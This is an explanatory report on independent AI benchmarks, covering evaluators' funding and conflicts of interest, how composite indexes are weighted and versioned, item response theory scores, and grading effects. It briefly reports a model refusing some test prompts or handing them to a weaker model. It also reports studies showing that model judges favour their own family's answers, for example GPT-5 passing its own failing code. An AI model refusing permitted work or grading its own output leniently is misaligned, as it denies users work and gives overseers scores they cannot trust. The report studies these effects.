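# Independent AI Benchmarks: Criticism of Their Methods, Transparency and Conflicts of Interest

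## Who runs independent AI benchmarks, and what must a reader take on trust?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models alone. Some organisations combine several benchmarks into a composite index, which is a weighted sum of their scores. The company Artificial Analysis, for example, combines nine in its Intelligence Index.

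Both the companies that build AI models and independent evaluators publish benchmark scores. Independent evaluators are organisations that test models they did not build, although the builders may still pay them. Buyers, investors, regulators and journalists rely on the scores. Critics object that evaluators often withhold the information needed to check a score, including the questions, the grading and the names of their funders. Some of this secrecy protects the test, because a developer can train a model on any public question.

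### One score and what it would take to check it

In late 2026 the top entry in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* was "Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max, Default Fallback)", which scored 1811, with a margin of −9 to +10. The benchmark imitates long office projects. It tests agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. The agent reads a project's files and produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Scores are Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which only the gaps between models matter. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. An outsider would need to know six things to check the 1811 score.

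1. The questions. Artificial Analysis keeps all 91 tasks behind the score secret. They form a private test set, which stays unpublished so that nobody can train a model on it. The danger is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason for dropping a widely used test built from real software bugs. Artificial Analysis has released one extra project as a sample, but it does not count toward the score.

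2. How the evaluator chose the questions. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two equally able models that each solve half of a large pool of tasks. A test made only of tasks that one solves and the other fails would make equals look like master and dunce. They accuse Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, of a related bias, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Outsiders cannot look for such a tilt in questions they have never seen.

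3. The exact model and its settings. "Max" is the reasoning effort, roughly how long the model may think; one notch lower, the same model scores 1736. "Default Fallback" presumably refers to a practice that *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. It refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a score under one name could be the work of two models. Then there is the harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and limits during a test. Here it is a program called Stirrup, which, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, allows up to 500 turns per task and no internet access.

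4. The grading rule. Part of the score comes from pass-or-fail criteria and part from comparing two models' work side by side. Model judges, language models that grade another model's answers, do most of this. Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with one of them deciding each verdict.

5. The chance error. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score that rests on a limited number of questions or votes. When the research nonprofit Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error was 2.2 points. On AA-Briefcase the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, has 1796 with a margin of −10 to +11, so the ranges of the top two overlap.

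6. The evaluator's interests. Artificial Analysis tests models privately for companies that build AI, as its founders told the podcast Latent Space in January 2026.

Artificial Analysis has published the agent's instructions, the harness and the names of the judges, so critics can examine and challenge them. But nobody outside the company can rerun the 91 tasks, so readers must take the score on trust. They must also trust that the model tested is the one on sale. According to the notes for the podcast episode *Artificial Analysis*, the company opens accounts that do not carry its own domain name, so that a developer cannot quietly serve it a different version.

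### Why outsiders test at all

A developer that tests its own model chooses the prompt, the harness and the number of attempts behind each score. The founders of Artificial Analysis say this is why they run tests themselves. They cite Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google reported as beating GPT-4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU with an elaborate prompting method. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, made the same complaint at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024): "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

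Developers still supply most of the scores for leading models, and independent checks follow weeks to months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone may download. Only eight included any test by a third party, and 22 took some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different. Developers also choose which tests to mention. The developers of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, report no score on GPQA Diamond, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) could not establish whether they never ran the test or ran it without publishing the result.

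When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the gap between the developer's score and an outsider's was unusually wide. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's announcement gave the model 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, up from 98.6% in a draft for journalists. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the benchmark, reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

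That harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down for later. OpenAI had already objected to it in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize ran Astra a second time with similar features switched on, and it scored 99.9%. Reasoning effort mattered much less in this version, with Astra's scores never falling below 96.7%, compared with a range of 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness.

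The outside test largely confirmed OpenAI's number, but also showed that 37 points of it depended on the harness. The 99.9% is probably more useful to a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own tools, while the 62.7% is better for comparing developers under equal conditions. ARC Prize has promised to publish and label both kinds of score from now on. Scores have since approached the test's maximum, and in November ARC Prize's *Results* put newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all above 97%.

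Gaps like this are far from universal. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight developers' models from 2023 to 2025 and found no difference larger than chance would explain. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, but the average excess was only about one point, which could also be chance. This is decent evidence against routine inflation on a simple multiple-choice test, but not much evidence about agent benchmarks, where the harness can also affect the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%.

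### What the evaluators live on

Epoch AI gets most of its money from donations. Its *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. But Epoch AI also discloses contracts with large AI developers. One of these, OpenAI's commission of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, led to a dispute over secrecy. Epoch AI also keeps part of its funds in chip and AI stocks.

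Artificial Analysis and Arena are businesses that sell research or evaluations. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions starting at $417 a month per seat, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, and also earns money from advice and private testing. Its founders told Latent Space that "no one pays to be on the website". Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers, sells evaluations to developers.

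Scale AI and Surge AI mainly sell training data, and their customers include the developers whose models they rank. Wohnig and colleagues note that Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use private test sets. Surge AI, by contrast, has published its GDP.pdf benchmark, which consists of 100 tasks about long professional documents.

Cognition, which makes a coding agent, and Zapier, which connects office applications, publish benchmarks for the kind of work their products do. Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Both companies depend on other firms' models, so they presumably gain more than publicity if model developers compete on their benchmarks.

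University groups rely on grants and salaries. Researchers at New York University wrote GPQA, and a group at Carnegie Mellon wrote ExploitBench, which tests how well models find ways to attack browser software. Academic authors tend to publish their questions, which makes their benchmarks easy to check, but the questions can then easily end up in models' training data. Governments also test models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for governments and philanthropists to pay for much more testing outside the developers' own laboratories.

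The organisation that reports a score is often not the one that wrote the test. Benchmarks from Zapier, Surge AI and Cognition make up a quarter of the Intelligence Index's weight. AI developers also write tests. Artificial Analysis runs OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and CAISI uses OpenAI's FrontierScience. A reader checking for conflicts of interest may therefore have to look into several companies.

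### Three senses of independence

When an evaluator calls itself independent, it may mean only that it did not build the models it tests, which is easy to verify. Financial independence is stricter and requires that no developer in the ranking pay the evaluator, whether for private tests, training data or a commissioned benchmark. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both fall short of this, and an outsider usually cannot tell by how much because contracts are seldom public. Independence of method means that the evaluator chooses the questions, harness, settings and grading itself.

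An evaluator can be institutionally independent of a developer and still follow its advice on how to test its model. CAISI is a government body with no stake in the Chinese developer Z.ai, but for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) it ran the model with Z.ai's recommended settings and used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. Artificial Analysis also changes its usual temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, when a developer recommends another.

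An evaluator who ignores a developer's advice on test conditions may get a score that reflects a poor setup rather than the model's ability, which is roughly OpenAI's criticism of the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. But each piece of advice the evaluator accepts brings the outside score closer to the developer's own, and outside tests are needed because developers can choose the conditions of their own tests. CAISI limited this problem by first reproducing some of Z.ai's published results, to check that it was running the model properly, and then adding tests of its own that Z.ai had not reported.

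### Who acts on the scores

Artificial Analysis estimates that thousands of enterprises consult its website every day when choosing AI products, and it does have paying subscribers. Investors also pay for this kind of work. *Work with our experts* lists Sequoia Capital and a unit of the hedge fund Bridgewater among Epoch AI's current and former clients, along with the European Union's AI Office. Forlini reports that a place at the top of a leaderboard helps developers win customers and sometimes recruit engineers.

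A government evaluator can take no money from developers and still work for people who hope for a particular result. The clearest example in policy is the US government's assessment of Chinese models. When CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

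The next dispute, in spring 2026, depended on which tests were counted. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 model was level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by at most six points on GPQA Diamond and three mathematics tests, but by 34 points on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not released. Outsiders cannot examine PortBench for bias, which would be a serious weakness if CAISI's finding rested on that test alone. But V4 also trailed by 33 points on an abstract reasoning test that belongs to ARC Prize, and by 39 on a set of hacking challenges from a university's teaching platform. CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. The lag is therefore probably real, although the eight-month figure depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them.

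## How is a composite index built, and how far do its choices decide the ranking?

Anyone who builds a composite index has to choose the tests, put their results on a common scale, and decide how much each test counts and when to change the tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a good example because the company publishes most of these choices. Version 5 appeared on 27 October 2026. Version 5.0.1, which regraded one test, followed in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a page of results, already labels the index v5.0.2.

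### Nine tests in four categories

Artificial Analysis sorts the nine tests into four categories and gives each category 25% of the weight. A model's index score is the weighted average of its results, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for long office projects | 91 | 15% | none (Elo rating) |
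| | AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs from a command line | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do research tasks from a command line | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
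| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 3,000 | 15% | 0.003 (accuracy only) |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

The last column is the weight divided by the number of tasks. One CritPt problem counts for as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. A model that reliably solves four more CritPt problems gains one index point, which was the gap between first and second place when version 5 came out.

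Artificial Analysis explains why it adds and drops tests. It wants tasks close to real work, tests that the leading models have not yet mastered, and private questions or answers, which now carry 60% of the weight. It also explains some technical choices, such as extracting the document text for GDP.pdf itself because developers' own document-upload features would add differences that do not come from the model.

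The company mostly states the weights without explaining them. Neither the announcement of version 5 nor the methodology gives a reason for weighting the four categories equally, for the 15–10 split between FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, or for cutting GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%. In June the company had raised the category then called Agents to 34%, to emphasise tasks that models carry out with tools. In October it returned the category to 25% without saying why.

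### From test results to index points

Most of the tests produce a percentage, which Artificial Analysis can simply multiply by the weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has no natural minimum or maximum. The company therefore subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test at launch with 1812:

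(1812 − 500) / 2000 = 0.656, and 0.656 × 15 = 9.8 index points.

Each 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 index points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point advantage wins about 64% of its comparisons.

The divisor acts as a second weight. If the company divided by 1,000, 100 Elo points would be worth 1.5 index points, and AA-Briefcase would create twice as large a gap between models' index scores while its official weight stayed at 15%. Artificial Analysis says that a fixed range keeps the test's contribution stable, and that it may change the numbers later to keep models distinguishable. It does not say why it chose 500 and 2,000.

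The company also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, but the published rating can keep changing. Sonnet 5.5's has since fallen from 1812 to 1811. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who keeps a gallery of model designs, therefore warns readers not to rebuild the official total from the published results. The differences are usually small, but an outsider cannot reproduce the number exactly even with every test result.

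Percentages have a similar problem, because scores vary much more on some tests than on others. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each make up 15% of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 46% to 28% on FrontierCode, which put it 2.7 index points ahead. On Terminal-Bench-Science it won by 59% to 13%, which was worth 6.9 points. Between these two models, Terminal-Bench-Science counted for about two and a half times as much as FrontierCode.

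The scoring rule for each test also affects the index. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but no credit for a task in which the model does something forbidden. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% by this rule, although it fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks. If the company had counted only fully completed tasks, Astra would have lost about 1.3 index points, and other models would have lost different amounts.

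The choice of scoring rule can even reverse a ranking, as AA-Omniscience shows. The test measures a model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is roughly how often it gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. In January 2026 VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 (54% against 43%) but had a higher hallucination rate (88% against 58%). The test's own leaderboard subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Gemini led it by 13 to 10.

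The Intelligence Index used the same answers differently, giving equal weight to accuracy and to 100 minus the hallucination rate. That works out to 42.5 for Claude and 33 for Gemini. Since June, accuracy has counted double, which would give Claude 42.7 and Gemini 40, reducing Claude's lead from more than nine points to less than three.

### What happens when the weights change

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its index with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 57, GPT-6.1 Sol at 55 and Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Opus 5.5 beat Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode and lost by 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each test has a weight of 15%, so each result changes the difference between their index scores by 0.6 points, and the two cancel out.

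If the company had moved 10 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5 would have gained 0.10 × (59 − 46) = 1.3 points and Astra 0.10 × (63 − 42) = 2.1 points. Opus 5.5's lead would have shrunk by 0.8 points.

The published totals are rounded, so they don't show whether that would change the winner. A lead of 58 to 57 could be anything from almost zero to almost two points. If the lead was exactly one point, moving 12.5 points of weight would erase it. That is a large shift, but not an unusual one for this index. Version 5 gave 15% of the weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, which had not been in the index before.

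The same calculation works for any two tests:

change in the lead = weight moved × (lead on the test that gains weight − lead on the test that loses it).

Moving weight from HLE-Diamond to CritPt would hurt Opus 5.5 more. It led by 68% to 64% on HLE-Diamond but trailed by 61% to 72% on CritPt, so a shift of 10 points would cost it 1.5 points of its lead. (Astra got its 72% at high effort, while its index total is for maximum effort, at which it did no better on CritPt. The true cost may therefore be smaller.)

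A change in weights is much less likely to reverse a larger gap. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by eight points. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from one test to another would close that gap only if Gemini did 80 points better against Opus 5.5 on the second test than on the first, which is very unlikely for leading models. The index is therefore a fairly reliable guide to which models belong near the top, but not to the order of models one or two points apart.

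Even an eight-point gap can mislead a buyer with one particular use in mind. When version 5 came out, six different models each led at least one of the nine tests, so which model came first overall could depend on the weights. Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench-AA with 78%. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, although it was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall.

### Choosing questions by which models can solve them

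The CritPt v2 test has 70 problems, but only 40 count toward the index. Artificial Analysis removed the other 30. Seven frontier models had solved these in all five attempts, so they could not help to rank those models.

The filter removes the same 30 problems from all seven models' scores, and each model had solved all 30. A model that had solved 54 of the 70 problems (77%) now has 24 of 40 (60%). The models stay in the same order, but every gap between them grows by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75, so a four-point lead becomes a seven-point lead. The filter therefore gives CritPt more influence at the top of the ranking, just as a higher weight would.

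The filter can be unfair to one of the seven models when it is compared with a model outside the group. If both solved 54 of the 70 problems, but the outside model failed three of the easy ones, the outside model would keep 27 of its solutions and score 67.5% on the hard subset, against 60% for the other. That difference is worth 0.75 index points. Artificial Analysis does not name the seven models, so readers cannot tell whose scores are affected.

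The effect is probably small among the leading models, because any model as strong as the seven should solve nearly all of the 30 easy problems. Artificial Analysis also runs all 70 problems and lists the full CritPt v2 as a separate evaluation, so anyone can compare a model's two results.

The original Humanity's Last Exam used the much harsher filter that Wohnig and colleagues object to, keeping only questions that certain models had failed. If two equally good models each solve half of the candidate questions, filtering with one of them could leave that model with a score of zero and the other with about 50%. Artificial Analysis warns about this bias in its methodology and discourages comparing other models with those used as filters, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filter models are all old now, so the warning matters little for today's leading models.

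Filtering by model performance is defensible when it removes only questions that every filter model solves, when those models come from several developers, and when the evaluator names them and also reports the unfiltered score. CritPt meets the first condition and reports the unfiltered score, but does not name the filter models. The revision of AA-Omniscience is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, partly by removing "saturated questions", but gives neither the rule nor the models it used. The test has a weight of 15% in the index, compared with 10% for CritPt. The company reports that scores on the test's own scale fell by only two points on average.

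An evaluator can avoid the problem by filtering questions on human performance. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter doesn't directly help or hurt any model, but it doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy.

### Five major versions in ten months

| Version | Date (2026) | Main changes | Agents or Knowledge Work / Coding / Science / General |
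|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Dropped MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles); added GDPval-AA (office tasks), AA-Omniscience and CritPt | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| 4.1 | 16 June | Harder versions of three tests; dropped IFBench (following instructions) | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; dropped GPQA Diamond | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
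| 4.3 | September | Added AutomationBench-AA in place of a customer-service test; moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 5.0 | 27 October | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (long documents); revised three tests | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

There were smaller updates in between. None of the ten tests in version 4.0 is still in the index in its original form.

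The tests of office and document work that version 5.0 groups under Knowledge Work, together with the discarded GDPval-AA, fell from 40% of the index's weight in version 4.3 to 25% in version 5.0. The first category's weight shows only part of this drop, from 30% to 25%, because the company also moved GDP.pdf into that category from the General category.

A new version of an index can change a model's score a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on 6 August. In September, under version 4.3, it gave the model 51. The tests had become harder, so putting the two scores on one chart would wrongly suggest that the model had got worse.

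New versions of the index can also change the ranking. On 3 September the company described GPT-6 Astra as performing similarly to the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the index. Version 4.2 came out the next day and put Astra four points ahead. In version 4.3 the gap was six points, and Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. In version 5, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored no more than 55.

Several users have complained that they can no longer follow progress over time. The blogger datamager contrasts AI indexes with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which changes its questions every year and still produces comparable scores. Globaia, which publishes charts about global trends, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because only the newest models had been re-scored for version 5, so its chart could no longer go back to 2023. According to Raschka's figures, only 15 of the 87 models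 in the gallery with a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5 total on 2 November.

Artificial Analysis (2026) answered the complaint about timing before it was made, when it announced version 4.2. It said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches, and was acting now because models were improving so quickly. It called GPQA Diamond an exceptional test that was now saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum. It had brought the changes in versions 4.2 and 4.3 forward from version 5, and said that each "stands on its own merits".

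The argument about saturation is sound. If the leading models all score between 93% and 95% on a test with a weight of 10%, the test can separate them by at most 0.2 index points. Keeping it would waste nearly all of that weight. Good replacements are also hard to find. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while creating meaningful tests for the best models is not well understood.

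The reply is less convincing about timing. An evaluator that waits until after a launch already knows how the new model performs on the old tests, and may know how it performs on the possible replacements, so in choosing the tests it also helps decide the model's rank. There is no evidence that Artificial Analysis chose tests to favor or hurt any developer, and it says it had been working on version 5 for months. But outsiders cannot check what it knew when it chose the tests. CAISI avoided this doubt in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

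Artificial Analysis has partly conceded the point about comparing models over time. Alongside version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index, which it says places models released years apart on one consistent scale. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that Epoch AI had already applied to AI models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates a capability C for every model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for every benchmark, so that they fit the scores as well as possible:

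expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

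Epoch AI scores models on an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, the highest score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

This approach handles saturation automatically. Between an ECI of 160 and 170, the formula's expected score on ARC-AGI rises only from about 96% to 99%. That difference is too small to separate such models well, so the benchmark has little influence on their estimates, but it still helps place older models. Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark without starting a new scale, as long as some models have taken both the old and new tests.

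Epoch AI also publishes two things that a weighted average leaves out: a 90% interval for each score and a minimum set of results for each model. A model does not need to take every test, but at least four of its scores must lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI derives each benchmark's influence from the data instead of choosing weights by hand, such as 25% for coding.

That last feature replaces one value judgement with another, because a benchmark has more influence when its results fit closely with those of the other benchmarks, whether or not it measures anything useful. The formula assumes that one general ability underlies all the scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field, and it publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

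People still choose the benchmarks, and Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. If the collection contained many similar mathematics tests, the estimate of general ability would lean toward mathematics. Epoch AI also leaves out tests with Elo ratings, including rankings based on people's votes, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

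Artificial Analysis runs all nine tests in its Intelligence Index itself, while Epoch AI combines its own results with those from other leaderboards and from developers, who may report only their best ones. Epoch AI says that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whatever the outcome. It also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, which would make their models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

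The scale isn't completely fixed either. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new data arrive, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, deliberately uses the simplest framework possible, which assumes that scores rise roughly in line with capability unless a benchmark is far too easy or too hard for the model. Epoch AI called the original work "just an early attempt" and disclosed that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, had funded it and taken part in it.

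The ECI is the better choice for charting progress over several years. The Intelligence Index has two advantages for comparing current models, since it scores both models on the same tests under similar conditions and readers can see and change its weights.

### Is a single number worth having?

The strongest reason for an index is that it helps buyers narrow the field when they may face dozens of models, each with its own list of favourable results. A fixed set of tests stops developers from choosing which results to show. Averaging also limits the damage from one bad test. An error of 10 points on GDP.pdf, for example, moves the total by only half a point. Artificial Analysis calls its index a "more useful synthesis comparison" than any other metric in existence, but offers no evidence that the index predicts how well models serve their users.

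Researchers who study measurement are sceptical of averages for that reason. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points out that a model's average accuracy gives little information about why it succeeds or where it fails. It adds that benchmark designers often do not formally establish that their tests measure what they are meant to.

An average also lets a strength hide a weakness. In Raschka's data, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 31.7 for General, 18.9 for Coding and 13.0 for Science. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total but score twice as high in Science. A geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, would give Mistral Large 4 only 23.7. Which mean is better depends on whether the user needs a model that is good at everything.

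The index tests models in English and mostly on text, so a company that needs Japanese customer support or image analysis learns little from it. Raschka uses the total only as a broad check on a new model and keeps the four category scores beside it, which seems right. Four of the nine tests are enough to show why. Based on those results, a physics group would probably prefer Astra and a team maintaining open-source software would probably prefer Opus 5.5, whichever model is a point ahead in the total.

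## How much do graders, settings and chance change a score?

Each test result in a composite index already reflects many of the evaluator's decisions. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert academic questions, is the simplest example because the model answers each question once, in a single message.

### From a question to a score

Artificial Analysis sends the model a prompt from the test's authors that asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. The model gets no tools on this test, though it may run Python code on the physics test CritPt. The test has 272 questions with images. A model that cannot read images receives only their text, and the company still counts these questions, so the model could lose up to 27 points on the test, or 2.7 points on the Intelligence Index.

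If the connection to the model fails, Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, and its staff review any question that failed every time. If every service that offers a closed model blocks a question, the model may lose the point, though the company calls the effect immaterial.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then grades the response by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the official one, allowing small numerical differences.

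Even this simple kind of grading affects scores. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced three older graders with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated a customer-service test. Most models moved by less than a point on the index, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The leaders seem to have moved more than most. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores of 61, 60 and 59. By 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had them in the same order at 63, 62 and 61, a gain of more than one point each even allowing for rounding.

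Tests of agents involve more decisions. Artificial Analysis stops an agent after 50 turns on AutomationBench-AA, 500 on FrontierCode and 1,000 on Terminal-Bench-Science. If an agent runs out of time on FrontierCode, the company grades the software as the agent left it. It also limits how long a program can run when it grades the SciCode test. In September, it raised that limit from 60 seconds to 300 after finding that it was failing correct but slow programs.

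Two evaluators can therefore get different scores from the same tasks. On GDP.pdf, Surge AI gives each model the original document and uses a Google model as judge, while Artificial Analysis supplies extracted text and uses an OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not comparable. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two published SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that were about ten points apart. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon trying to decide which to cite and could not. The scores came from different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

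### Do model judges favour their own family?

Model judges work in two main ways. In rubric grading, the judge checks one piece of work against each item on a list of criteria. In pairwise grading, it compares two pieces of work and picks the better one or declares a tie. AA-Briefcase uses rubrics for correctness and pairwise grading for the quality of analysis and presentation.

Language models do at least part of the grading on tests that make up 60% of the Intelligence Index. One of these tests, AA-Briefcase, makes up 15% of the index. On the other four, which make up 45%, the only model judge comes from OpenAI, whose own models the index ranks.

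Researchers have long suspected that judges favour answers from their own model or related models. This is hard to measure, because a judge from a strong family may prefer that family's answers on merit. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a judge from each of four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders. This produced 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own answers.

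They then compared how each family's answers did with the related judge and with the other three. The answers were the same, so their quality could not explain a difference. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, or 6.7 on average. The simpler method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. It misleadingly made the judge from Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased and the judge from Yi, the weakest, look almost neutral.

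Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges could predict text from their own model family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity caused it.

In the same experiment, the judge picked a different winner in 55% of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Showing every pair in both orders cancels this error but doubles the number of judgments needed. The models were fairly old and small, so current judges may be more consistent.

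Rubrics leave less room for taste, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that models can favour their own work even when grading with a rubric. They used tasks that a computer program can check, so they knew which verdicts were wrong, and measured how often twelve models passed work that had failed. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. Such errors were rare, though, because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Most of the other judges had ratios below 2, and on a test of following instructions only two judges showed a statistically clear bias.

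On HealthBench, where doctors' criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjustment for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers nearly 11 points higher, while the Llama judges did not strongly favour their own. Pairwise grading produced more favouritism than rubrics did.

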